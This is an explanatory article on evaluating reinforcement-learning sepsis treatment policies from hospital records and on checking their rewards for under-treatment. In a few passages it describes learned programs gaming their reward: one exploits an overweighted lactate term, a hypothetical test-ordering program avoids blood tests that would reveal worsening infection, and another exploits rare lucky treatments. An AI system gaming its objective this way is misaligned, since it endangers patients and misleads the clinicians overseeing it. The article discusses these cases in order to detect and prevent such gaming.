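Effective samples can be small even without long stays. In the stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, each patient had only two decision points and six possible treatments, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. The paper attributes this to rarely used treatments, one of which only 2.5% of patients received. It proposes 10% as a minimum and does not rely on importance sampling for its main results.

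One remedy is to evaluate a softened policy that sometimes does what clinicians would do. Sun and Tang use

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] + \varepsilon\,\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

where $a^*$ is the recommended treatment, $\hat\pi_b$ is the estimated clinicians' policy, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a disagreement multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of 0. If the policy disagreed with the woman's clinicians only at step 2, her weight would be 1.9 × 0.1 × 1.9, or 0.36.

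Softening gives more patients weight in the estimate, but it does little to expose under-treatment. In the example of 1,000 patients, it lowers the weighted estimate for never treating from 80 to 79, still well above the clinicians' 70. Patients in shock now have small weights, but clinicians treated all of them, so their outcomes don't show what happens without treatment.

### Filling the gaps with a model

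Other methods predict what would have happened to patients whose treatment differed from the new policy's choices. Model-based evaluation estimates from the records how patients move between states under each treatment, then simulates the policy. Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a network to predict the policy's return, using the Bellman equation with the treatment the policy would choose next rather than the highest-valued one. This avoids the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. In the stroke study, values taken directly from the learning algorithm were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

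Both methods use every patient, so they vary less from sample to sample. But they still have to guess the results of treatments that nobody received, and the guesses can be wildly optimistic, like the value of 70 that Gottesman and colleagues' model gave their learned policy. They judged it with a quick check. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and stays average $T$ steps, a policy's value under a ±100 reward is roughly

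$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,\big[100(1-m) - 100m\big]$$

With their discount factor of 0.95, a value of 70 would require no deaths and an average stay of about seven steps, roughly half the real average. (The paper says fewer than six, but its own formula gives seven.)

A model can fit the records closely and still fail this way. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues describe simulating 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with 22.5% in the data, and stays of 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the care it was built from. But a different policy would give simulated patients less common treatments, for which the model has few records, and the check doesn't test those.

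Doubly robust estimates combine a model with importance sampling. They start from the model's prediction and correct it using patients whose treatment matched the policy. For a single decision, the estimate for each patient is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\,\big(R - \hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the model's prediction for the policy, and $\hat Q(s,a)$ is its prediction for the treatment the patient received. The estimate is sound if either the model or the weights are accurate. Riachi and colleagues note that it still depends on the effective sample size.

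The correction disappears for an untried treatment. In the earlier example of values borrowed from healthier patients, a network estimated the value of mild treatment in severe illness as +10 when the true value was −80. All the severely ill patients had received intensive treatment, so the fraction in the formula is 0 for all of them under a policy of mild treatment. The doubly robust estimate is therefore +10, the same as the network's incorrect estimate.

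Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy. This advantage disappeared under the weighted estimator that used no model, so they suspected that the model's overestimate of the learned policy's value had biased the first result.

Recent work relies heavily on these combined methods. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy in which a language model proposes treatments that clinicians would be likely to give and a value network chooses among them. On 500 test patients, with survival scored as +1 and death as −1, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' value (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result.

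That gain is hard to believe as a real improvement in survival. Ignoring the discount, 0.214 corresponds to 10.7 percentage points of survival. Only 15.2% of the test patients died, so the policy would have had to prevent about seven in ten deaths. Pei and colleagues argue that the two methods fail in different ways, but their doubly robust estimate starts from the same fitted Q-evaluation models, so the agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems. Where few patients received treatment that matched the policy, the two estimates will agree even if both are wrong. The confidence interval treats those models as fixed, so it reflects chance differences between patients but not errors in the models.

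Some researchers convert estimated values into mortality rates, which makes such claims easier to judge. *DeepEN* relates estimated values to observed deaths among patients treated by clinicians, then applies the same relationship to the learned policy. This conversion can correct an error in scale that affects all the estimates, but an overestimate that affects only the learned policy remains and produces an implausibly low death rate.

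### The U-shaped plot

Researchers also often plot mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses, as Raghu and colleagues did. The plot is U-shaped if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero and rises on either side. This shape does not by itself establish that patients do best when clinicians happen to follow the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for their learned policy and got a convincing U-shaped curve. They then drew it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and got similar curves. For vasopressors, the three policies' curves were indistinguishable.

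The no-treatment curve arises because the recommended dose is always zero, so the difference is just the dose the patient received, which tends to be higher for sicker patients.

Other policies produce almost the same curve because of how researchers sort doses into levels. Under the AI Clinician's quartiles, the midpoints of fluid levels 1, 2 and 3 are about 25, 115 and 355 mL. If a very sick patient received 3,000 mL, that dose is 2,645 to 2,975 mL above these recommendations and 3,000 mL above no treatment. Unless the policy recommends the highest level, the difference between the received and recommended doses mostly measures how much fluid the patient got.

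The plot can also hide disagreements with the policy. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge in their reply that their version averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre more than the policy recommended and later a litre less would therefore count as having received the recommended dose throughout. They supplied a second plot that adds up the differences regardless of direction, so they no longer cancel out, but it still doesn't separate the effect of the dose from the effect of being sick enough to need it.

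Adjusting for severity helps only as far as the records capture it. Riachi and colleagues discuss a study of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in which patients did best when their doses were close to those the learned policy recommended, even after adjustment for severity scores. They object that statistical tests can't rule out confounding, and that the result doesn't validate the policy where its recommendations differ most from what clinicians do.

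### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for some of these problems. Its designers had built 500 versions of their model and estimated the value of four policies in each: the learned policy, the clinicians' policy, random treatment, and giving no drugs. Jeter and colleagues noticed that giving no drugs outscored the clinicians' policy in most versions, a result they said "does not pass the smell test".

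One proposed explanation for why evaluations approve under-treatment is importance sampling, which scores a learned policy mainly on patients whom clinicians treated as the policy would have. When a patient dies despite intensive treatment, the death lowers the clinicians' score, but it has little or no effect on the policy's score if the policy would have treated that patient differently. A policy that differs from clinicians on the hardest cases can therefore be scored with little or no weight on those cases.

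In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs excludes everyone who received any, so it "only evaluates the healthiest patients" and can't be compared with the others. But they denied that the learned policy benefited in the same way. It recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The clinicians' policy was closer to giving no drugs, yet it scored lowest of the three. They argued that if the bias towards untreated patients were strong, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment.

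The reply shows that the AI Clinician didn't withhold treatment across the board, but not that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were typical. The policy's recommendations are weak evidence about the evaluation, because the AI Clinician learned from its table of transitions and the designers applied importance sampling afterwards. For the same reason, Jeter and colleagues were wrong to suggest that importance sampling had made the program learn to avoid treatment. Importance sampling may still have influenced the final policy, since the designers used it to choose among the 500 candidates, which favours any candidate it overrates. The effective sample size would help settle the matter, but *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* lists it as unreported for Komorowski and colleagues' 2018 paper.

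Jeter and colleagues' own version of the program scored about 40, while the clinicians scored 15 to 20, based on 40% mortality among the patients. They estimated that the program would cut mortality to about 30%, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected to drawing conclusions from a single hand-picked case. They also considered the case odd because the patient's clinicians had themselves tolerated a mean pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

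Jeter and colleagues also wanted intermediate rewards for measures such as blood pressure, which the AI Clinician's designers had deliberately avoided. This change would probably not have removed the high score for giving no drugs. Untreated patients are more likely both to survive and to have normal blood pressure, so a weighted estimate would favour withholding drugs under either reward.

### Errors shared by the policy and its evaluation

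All of these methods estimate the return under a given reward. If that reward gives too much weight to a fall in lactate, a policy that exploits this will get a high return, and even a perfectly accurate evaluation will score it highly. A high score is evidence that the policy does well under the reward, but not that the reward is a good measure of how patients do. The stroke policy's advantage over clinicians, for instance, largely disappeared once the reward accounted for how ill patients had been at the start.

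Testing on new patients from the same hospital doesn't solve this, because their records have the same gaps. In the earlier example of two groups of patients in one state, importance sampling would score mild treatment at +62 and the clinicians at +37, although the true value of mild treatment is +18. New records with the same proportions would produce the same scores.

Riachi and colleagues describe a simulation in which Oberst and Sontag (2019) could compare such estimates with a policy's true performance. Simulated clinicians treated patients with sepsis almost optimally, choosing treatments at random 5% of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 of these patients, removed glucose levels and diabetes from the data, and learned a policy that could use only treatments seen in the records. Weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate both gave the policy a high value, but it did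 badly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

One of the policy's errors was under-treatment. It recommended stopping treatment for a patient with dangerously low glucose but otherwise normal vital signs, because a model trained on incomplete data predicted recovery. When the researchers restored the missing information, weighted importance sampling on new patients came close to the policy's true value, but the model-based estimate was still too high.

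A poor estimate of what clinicians do can cause a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues, who trained the program for ordering blood tests, compared it with policies that ordered tests at random. In their evaluation, a random policy that ordered a test only 1% of the time appeared to yield more information than the clinicians, who ordered tests more often. Riachi and colleagues suspect that the estimate of the clinicians' policy caused this result. Orders were rare overall, so the estimate may have given every patient a low probability of being tested. If clinicians test half the patients in some state but the estimated probability is 2%, each recorded test there counts 25 times as much as it should.

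*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes requiring more evidence for a recommendation the more immediate and irreversible the action is. Withholding a vasopressor from a patient in severe shock would be among the most immediate and irreversible actions. Yet retrospective evaluation offers the least evidence for that recommendation, because the records include hardly any patients in severe shock who went without a vasopressor.

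## How to check a reward before trusting the policy

A policy can score well overall and still under-treat the sickest patients, so its designers need to examine its recommendations for those patients and work out what produced them. The eight steps below do this, starting with the ones that need no trained policy. They can show that a recommendation has little or no evidence behind it, and often why, but they cannot prove that a policy is safe.

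All eight checks use the same invented case. A hospital trains a program on its own sepsis records. The program sorts patients into groups, keeps a table of values that start at 0, and receives +100 if a patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, without discounting. The finished policy recommends stopping vasopressors once a patient's SOFA score reaches 17.

### Step 1: Convert the reward into survival

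A reviewer should list every event that adds or subtracts points and express each one as an equivalent change in the chance of survival. The reward is suspect if a small change in a laboratory value is worth several percentage points of survival, or if a patient who deteriorates and then recovers can gain points overall. The list should also cover anything the program could do to avoid a penalty without helping the patient. Riachi and colleagues warn that a program that also ordered tests might avoid regular blood tests, because evidence of a worsening infection would lower its reward.

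The zero point can be checked the same way. With rewards of ±100, a starting value of 0 is equivalent to assuming that half of patients survive an untried treatment. In the hospital's records, 62% of patients with SOFA scores of 17 or more died, so for them any untried treatment starts out looking better than usual care. The hospital could have spotted this before training. But you can't tell from the formula alone what the program will learn, because that also depends on the records.

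### Step 2: Ask clinicians to rank pairs of stays

Show clinicians pairs of real stays, ask which went better, and check whether that stay also has the higher return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this comparison, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the clinicians and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank oppositely. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the clinicians. The score runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (complete agreement). Suppose clinicians prefer one stay in each of ten pairs, and a survival reward ranks six pairs the same way. In each of the other four, both patients survived but one was left permanently dependent on dialysis.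 The reward ignores that difference, so these pairs tie, and the score is 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77.

The two patients in a pair should start equally sick. Otherwise, clinicians may prefer one stay just because the patient was healthier, and even a harmless extra reward can change which stay has the higher return. With a potential of −0.125 times the SOFA score, a patient who starts at 16 gains 2 points over the stay and one who starts at 4 gains 0.5, however well clinicians treated them. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based rewards are guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the stays in each pair share the same starting conditions.

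In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between rewards for a simple game about finding food and water. They picked the reward that trained the better player 65% of the time from the formulas alone and 93% of the time with the coefficient. Scores based on 12 ranked games correlated closely with scores based on 1,200, so a short list may be enough. However, the rankings came from the game's true score, so the study doesn't show how reliably clinicians can rank hospital stays.

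The hospital's reward would do well on this step because clinicians agree that survival is better than death, yet the policy still under-treats patients. The step tests whether the reward scores good outcomes above bad ones, but not whether the program can identify which treatments lead to good outcomes.

### Step 3: Count the records

Count the recorded steps for each combination of severity and treatment, and average the returns.

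| SOFA score | Steps with a vasopressor | Average return | Steps without | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 300 | +60 | 9,700 | +88 |
| 5–10 | 3,000 | +44 | 9,000 | +70 |
| 11–16 | 2,400 | +6 | 600 | +20 |
| 17–24 | 400 | −24 | 0 | No data |

The zero in the bottom row means any value the program gives to stopping vasopressors in these patients is a guess. Untreated patients did better in every other band, but this is probably because clinicians gave vasopressors to the sicker patients in each band.

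The hospital should count patients as well as steps. If the 400 steps in the bottom row came from 50 patients, they contain only 50 outcomes. The hospital should also repeat the count for the program's own states, because a state that mixes patients with SOFA scores of 9 and 17 may contain many untreated steps that all come from the healthier patients. The hospital can use these counts to find where evidence is missing, but not to infer what that evidence would have shown.

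### Step 4: Compare doses within each severity band

After training, compare what the policy recommends with what clinicians gave, separately for each band.

| SOFA score | Clinicians gave a vasopressor | Policy recommends one |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3% | 2% |
| 5–10 | 25% | 22% |
| 11–16 | 80% | 71% |
| 17–24 | 100% | 0% |
| All steps | 24% | 20% |

Overall, the policy appears to use vasopressors modestly less than clinicians do. The severity bands show that it follows clinicians fairly closely until patients become extremely ill, then stops giving the drug entirely. Such a sudden change needs an explanation, although the comparison can't show whether the policy or the clinicians are right.

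Roggeveen and colleagues suggest a measure, "delta-Q", that can help decide which differences to review first. It is the value the program assigns to its own choice minus the value it assigns to the clinicians' choice. For the hospital's sickest patients, delta-Q is 0 − (−24), or 24 points. This means the program predicts that stopping vasopressors would save 12 more of these patients in every hundred, which an intensive care doctor would immediately recognise as implausible.

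### Step 5: Move the zero point

To check a reward, researchers can retrain the program with +100 for survival and 0 for death, then with 0 for survival and −100 for death, and change nothing else. The starting values must stay at 0 in both runs, because shifting them along with the reward would cancel out the effect being tested. Discounting should be off, because otherwise shifting the rewards would also change how much the program favours short stays. Any conservative penalty should be off because it can hide the effect.

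The program's recommendation depends on an arbitrary constant in the reward. When death scores 0, continuing vasopressors for the hospital's sickest patients is worth +38 and stopping the drugs is worth 0, so the program continues them. When survival scores 0 and death scores −100, continuing is worth −62, so the program stops them.

The recommendation to continue is much safer, but it has no better support in the records. A recommendation that passes this test may also lack evidence. A neural network may have estimated its value from data on healthier patients, or a few patients may have survived by luck.

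### Step 6: Measure severity more finely

One check is to retrain the program with more information about how sick each patient is, such as lactate, recent vasopressor doses or the separate parts of the SOFA score. If it now recommends treatment for the sicker patients in what used to be a single state, the original recommendation probably came from confounding by severity.

In the hospital's case, nothing changes, because clinicians gave vasopressors to every patient with a score of 17 or more. Suppose instead that they had given none in 60 of the 400 steps, mostly to patients who were already improving. The program would have returns for both options, so moving the zero point would make no difference, but separating the improving patients from the others could reverse the recommendation.

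After such a split, the sicker group may have no untreated patients left, so the designer should move the zero point again. This step cannot detect differences in severity that nobody recorded.

### Step 7: Change the reward and the random seed

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) varied the reward, input features, network design and time-step length in a sepsis program. They also varied the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as a neural network's starting parameters or the first grouping of patients. They found that such choices can change the learned policy significantly, and urged caution in interpreting the results.

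A designer should retrain the policy with several seeds and with at least one differently built reward, then compare the recommendations for the sickest patients. A recommendation that appears with only some seeds probably depends on chance. If a recommendation disappears when the designer removes a lactate or SOFA term from the reward, that term is the likely cause.

Consistent results are less informative. The hospital's policy would stop vasopressors with every seed, because every run starts the untried option at 0. Different rewards can also produce similar behaviour. In a study of ventilation and sedation described by Riachi and colleagues, Yu and colleagues compared a reward that weighted its seven parts equally with one whose weights were learned from clinicians' decisions. The two sets of weights were very different, but the resulting policies matched clinicians' sedative doses almost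 equally often (53.5% and 54.2%).

### Step 8: Score policies that should fail

One way to check a reward is to run the planned evaluation on a policy that never gives drugs and on one that chooses doses at random. For example, if the hospital's clinicians score 60, its learned policy 71, random doses 63 and no drugs 74, the learned policy's lead over the clinicians is no reason to trust it, because the same evaluation scores giving no drugs even higher.

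If the two bad policies had scored poorly, the hospital could have trusted the evaluation more, but mainly for moderately ill patients. In the top severity band, no recorded treatment matched the policy, so the effective sample size is zero, whatever the overall score.

### Telling the causes apart

The results of these steps form recognisable patterns:

| What changes the recommendation | What the records contain | Likely cause |
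|---|---|---|
| Moving the zero point | No similar patients on the recommended treatment | A favourable starting value for an untried treatment |
| Only a finer measure of severity | Many such patients, mostly less sick | Confounding by severity |
| A different seed or sample of patients | A few such patients who did well | Chance |
| Removing an intermediate reward | Records of both treatments | The part of the reward removed |
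| Nothing, not even reversing the reward | Nearly all patients on the recommended treatment | An algorithm that favours common treatments |

Real cases can have several causes at once. Untreated time steps shortly before death also need a separate check, because clinicians may have moved those patients to comfort care.

The hospital's case fits the top row. Its policy recommends stopping vasopressors at a SOFA score of 17 because the program uses an assumed survival rate of 50% for untreated patients, and no record contradicts it. Scoring death as 0 would remove the recommendation. But the hospital would still have no data on stopping the drug, so it should also bar the program from recommending it and leave the decision to clinicians.

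### Reading simulated stays beside real ones

Ji and colleagues developed trajectory inspection, a way for clinicians to investigate a recommendation in more detail. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from 20,090 admissions and looked for patients for whom it recommended much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and for patients whose outcomes it predicted would be far better than they actually were. For each chosen patient, they simulated five stays under the learned policy and compared them with the real stay and the medical notes.

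One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians had most often given patients in her state about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor, although her scans had shown signs of fluid in the lungs. In the training records, 148 of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment had survived, compared with all six who received the program's choice. If both treatments had a 92% survival rate, all six would survive about 60% of the time.

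Another was a man with pneumonia and a large lung tumour. The policy recommended restricting fluids and vasopressors, and he survived in all five simulations, two of which ended after only four hours. In reality, he, his family and his clinicians chose comfort care, and he died. The notes showed that changing his fluids and vasopressors could not have saved him, but the program had no information about the cancer.

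These two cases led Ji and colleagues to check the whole dataset. They found that simulated stays tended to end too soon, partly because of how the AI Clinician's designers had handled patients still in intensive care when the data window closed. The designers had linked each patient's last recorded step directly to survival or death at 90 days. In the model, a critically ill patient might therefore leave intensive care within four hours at any point in the stay, which could make stopping treatment look safer than it is. The designers had reported that simulated and real stays had nearly the same average length, but this doesn't show that the lengths were similarly distributed.

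Ji and colleagues also examined the 100 states in which clinicians had chosen the program's recommendation least often. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the program recommended a vasopressor in 87. The same kind of luck that produces under-treatment could explain this over-treatment, since the usual dose here is the lowest instead of the highest.

A designer worried about under-treatment should reverse the first search and look for recommendations that are rare and *milder* than usual care. Reading the records of a few stays can reveal faults that nobody thought to count, but it can't show how common a fault is, and clinicians who know how a patient fared may judge the treatment by the outcome.

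### Listing dangerous decisions in advance

Clinicians can also write down which decisions would be dangerous before they see any recommendations. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, together with some of its original designers. They followed a safety engineering method that links each hazard to a requirement the program must meet. Their four hazards were:

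- no vasopressor and little or no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure
- the highest vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure
- no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure who probably has too little fluid in the circulation
- the highest fluid dose for a patient who has already accumulated too much.

Mean blood pressure was below 55 mmHg at 29,089 of the 984,269 recorded decision points, and clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid at 54% of those low-pressure points. These patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, so clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some were probably receiving end-of-life care.

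They then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four definitions, and retrained the program. Because the rewards for survival and death are ±100, each penalty is equivalent to a drop of 15 percentage points in the probability of survival. They used trial and error to find a penalty large enough to change the policy.

| | Dangerous decisions |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 |
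| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, and its total dose was 12% below the clinicians'. But it still made 94% as many dangerous recommendations as the original. Festor and colleagues concluded that the change had reduced performance only slightly, since the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. These values are hard to believe because, without discounting, 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survived, and 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died.

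The method has two gaps that matter for the sickest patients. First, the penalty applies only to decisions in the records. In the invented hospital, no patient with a score of 17 or more went without a vasopressor, so the penalty would never apply and the value of stopping the drug would stay at 0. Only a rule that restricts the policy's recommendations would prevent it from recommending that these patients stop the drug.

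Second, the definition of under-treatment depends on the patient's current blood pressure. A patient with a pressure of 68 mmHg on a high dose of norepinephrine does not have low blood pressure, so a recommendation to stop the drug would not count as dangerous. The hospital could add a fifth hazard for stopping a high dose abruptly. It could also adapt Roggeveen and colleagues' restriction on ventilator settings and let the vasopressor dose change by only one level at a time, but a policy could still take a patient from the highest level to none in four steps, or 16 hours.

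### Screening rewards automatically

A designer can search for rewards that lead to acceptable policies instead of correcting one reward. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) accept a reward only if the resulting policy passes two tests. The policy's estimated value must be reasonably close to the clinicians' value, and the lower confidence limit calculated from the records must not be too far below that estimate. If a designer's reward fails, the method searches for the nearest set of reward weights that passes.

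The study applied the method to deciding when to take patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 admissions. The reward combined penalties for more than 48 hours of ventilation, having to reinsert the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator.

| What the designer's reward penalised | Effective sample size before the search | Effective sample size after | New weights (long ventilation, reinsertion, vital signs) |
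|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Reinsertion only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

The search increased the effective sample size each time, though 13.3 is still very small for a test set of 3,883 admissions. It also produced two small negative weights, which would turn a penalty into a reward. Clinicians should therefore review the new weights as carefully as the old ones.

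Prasad and colleagues tested their search in a simulator of HIV treatment, where they could compare the result with the true reward. They started with equal weights of about 0.33. The search raised the weight for white blood cells to 0.57, close to its true size of 0.5, and reduced the weight for the amount of virus to 0.11, close to its true size of 0.1.

The simulated records came from a program trained on the true reward, so staying close to them was a good guide. But hospital records also contain clinicians' mistakes. The accepted ventilator rewards favoured caution about taking patients off the machine, and Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians already tend to be too cautious.

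The two tests can also miss under-treatment. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the policy of never treating anyone had an estimated value of 72, based on 450 matching patients, compared with 70 for the clinicians. That policy would probably pass both tests, even though it leaves everyone in severe shock untreated. Applying the tests within each severity band would expose the problem, because no patient in shock matches the policy.

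### Simulators with known answers

In a simulator, researchers can run a policy and observe the result directly, but the result depends on what the simulator does when the policy chooses a treatment clinicians never gave. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built the simulator in *ICU-Sepsis* from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, with 716 states and the usual 25 treatments. If clinicians rarely or never used a treatment in a given state, the simulator replaces it with a random choice among the treatments they used more often.

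Choudhary and colleagues considered having such patients die immediately in the simulator, but rejected this because it would invent an outcome. Their solution is sensible for comparing algorithms, which is the simulator's purpose, but unsuitable for detecting under-treatment. If a policy withholds vasopressors from a patient in severe shock and clinicians always gave them, the simulated patient receives a vasopressor anyway. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to draw conclusions about treating real patients.

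It is more useful for showing the effect of rare treatments. The designers compared their usual minimum of 20 records per treatment with the AI Clinician's minimum of five:

| | Minimum of 20 | Minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, random doses | 78% | 74% |
| Survival, clinicians' policy | 78% | 77% |
| Survival, best possible policy | 88% | 96% |
| Average steps per stay, best possible policy | 11.0 | 24.8 |

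In the real data, 77% of patients survived and stays averaged 13.3 steps. Lowering the minimum cut mortality under the best policy from 12% to 4%, without adding any medical knowledge. Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the policy was exploiting rare treatments that happened to turn out well, so they removed allowed treatments at random, 32 times for each setting. Results varied more with the minimum of five, as they would if the policy depended on a few lucky records. A designer can run the same test on any model built from hospital records.

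Researchers can also use simulators to test the checks themselves. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* did this and found that retrospective evaluation can miss faults caused by fixed time steps. For under-treatment, researchers could build a simulator in which untreated shock is usually fatal, delete every record of untreated shock from the data, and see which of the eight steps detect the resulting error.

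### What only bedside studies can establish

In a silent trial, the program runs on live patient data, but the patients' clinicians don't see its recommendations. This can show whether laboratory results arrive in time, how the program handles missing values, and how often it would stop a vasopressor in a very sick patient. Clinicians can also review a worrying recommendation within hours, while they still remember things the records leave out, such as a conversation with the family. But because nobody follows the recommendations, a silent trial can't show how they would affect patients.

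Another question is whether clinicians would follow a bad recommendation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment that used the AI Clinician's suggested doses for 24 patient scenarios. The researchers deliberately included some patients for whom the suggested doses of both drugs were similar to those in the records, and others for whom only one was. To test whether clinicians would follow a recommendation to under-treat, such an experiment would need scenarios in which the program recommends stopping a vasopressor in severe shock.

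Only a randomised trial can reliably show whether patients do better when clinicians have access to the recommendations. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes decision support as appropriate at this stage, but calls for stronger evidence before any program acts without supervision.

Even a large trial could miss harm to the sickest patients. A trial would need about 8,200 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 37% with 80% power at the usual significance level. If 2% of the patients had SOFA scores of 17 or more, each group would contain about 80 of them. If the program raised their mortality from 62% to 77%, the overall death rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, and a benefit to everyone else could easily hide that increase. The researchers should therefore plan to report deaths by severity,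 and an independent committee should review deaths among the sickest patients during the trial.

It would be unethical to withhold vasopressors from patients in severe shock just to test whether a program is right. If a program recommends withholding them, its designers should remove that option before the trial begins.
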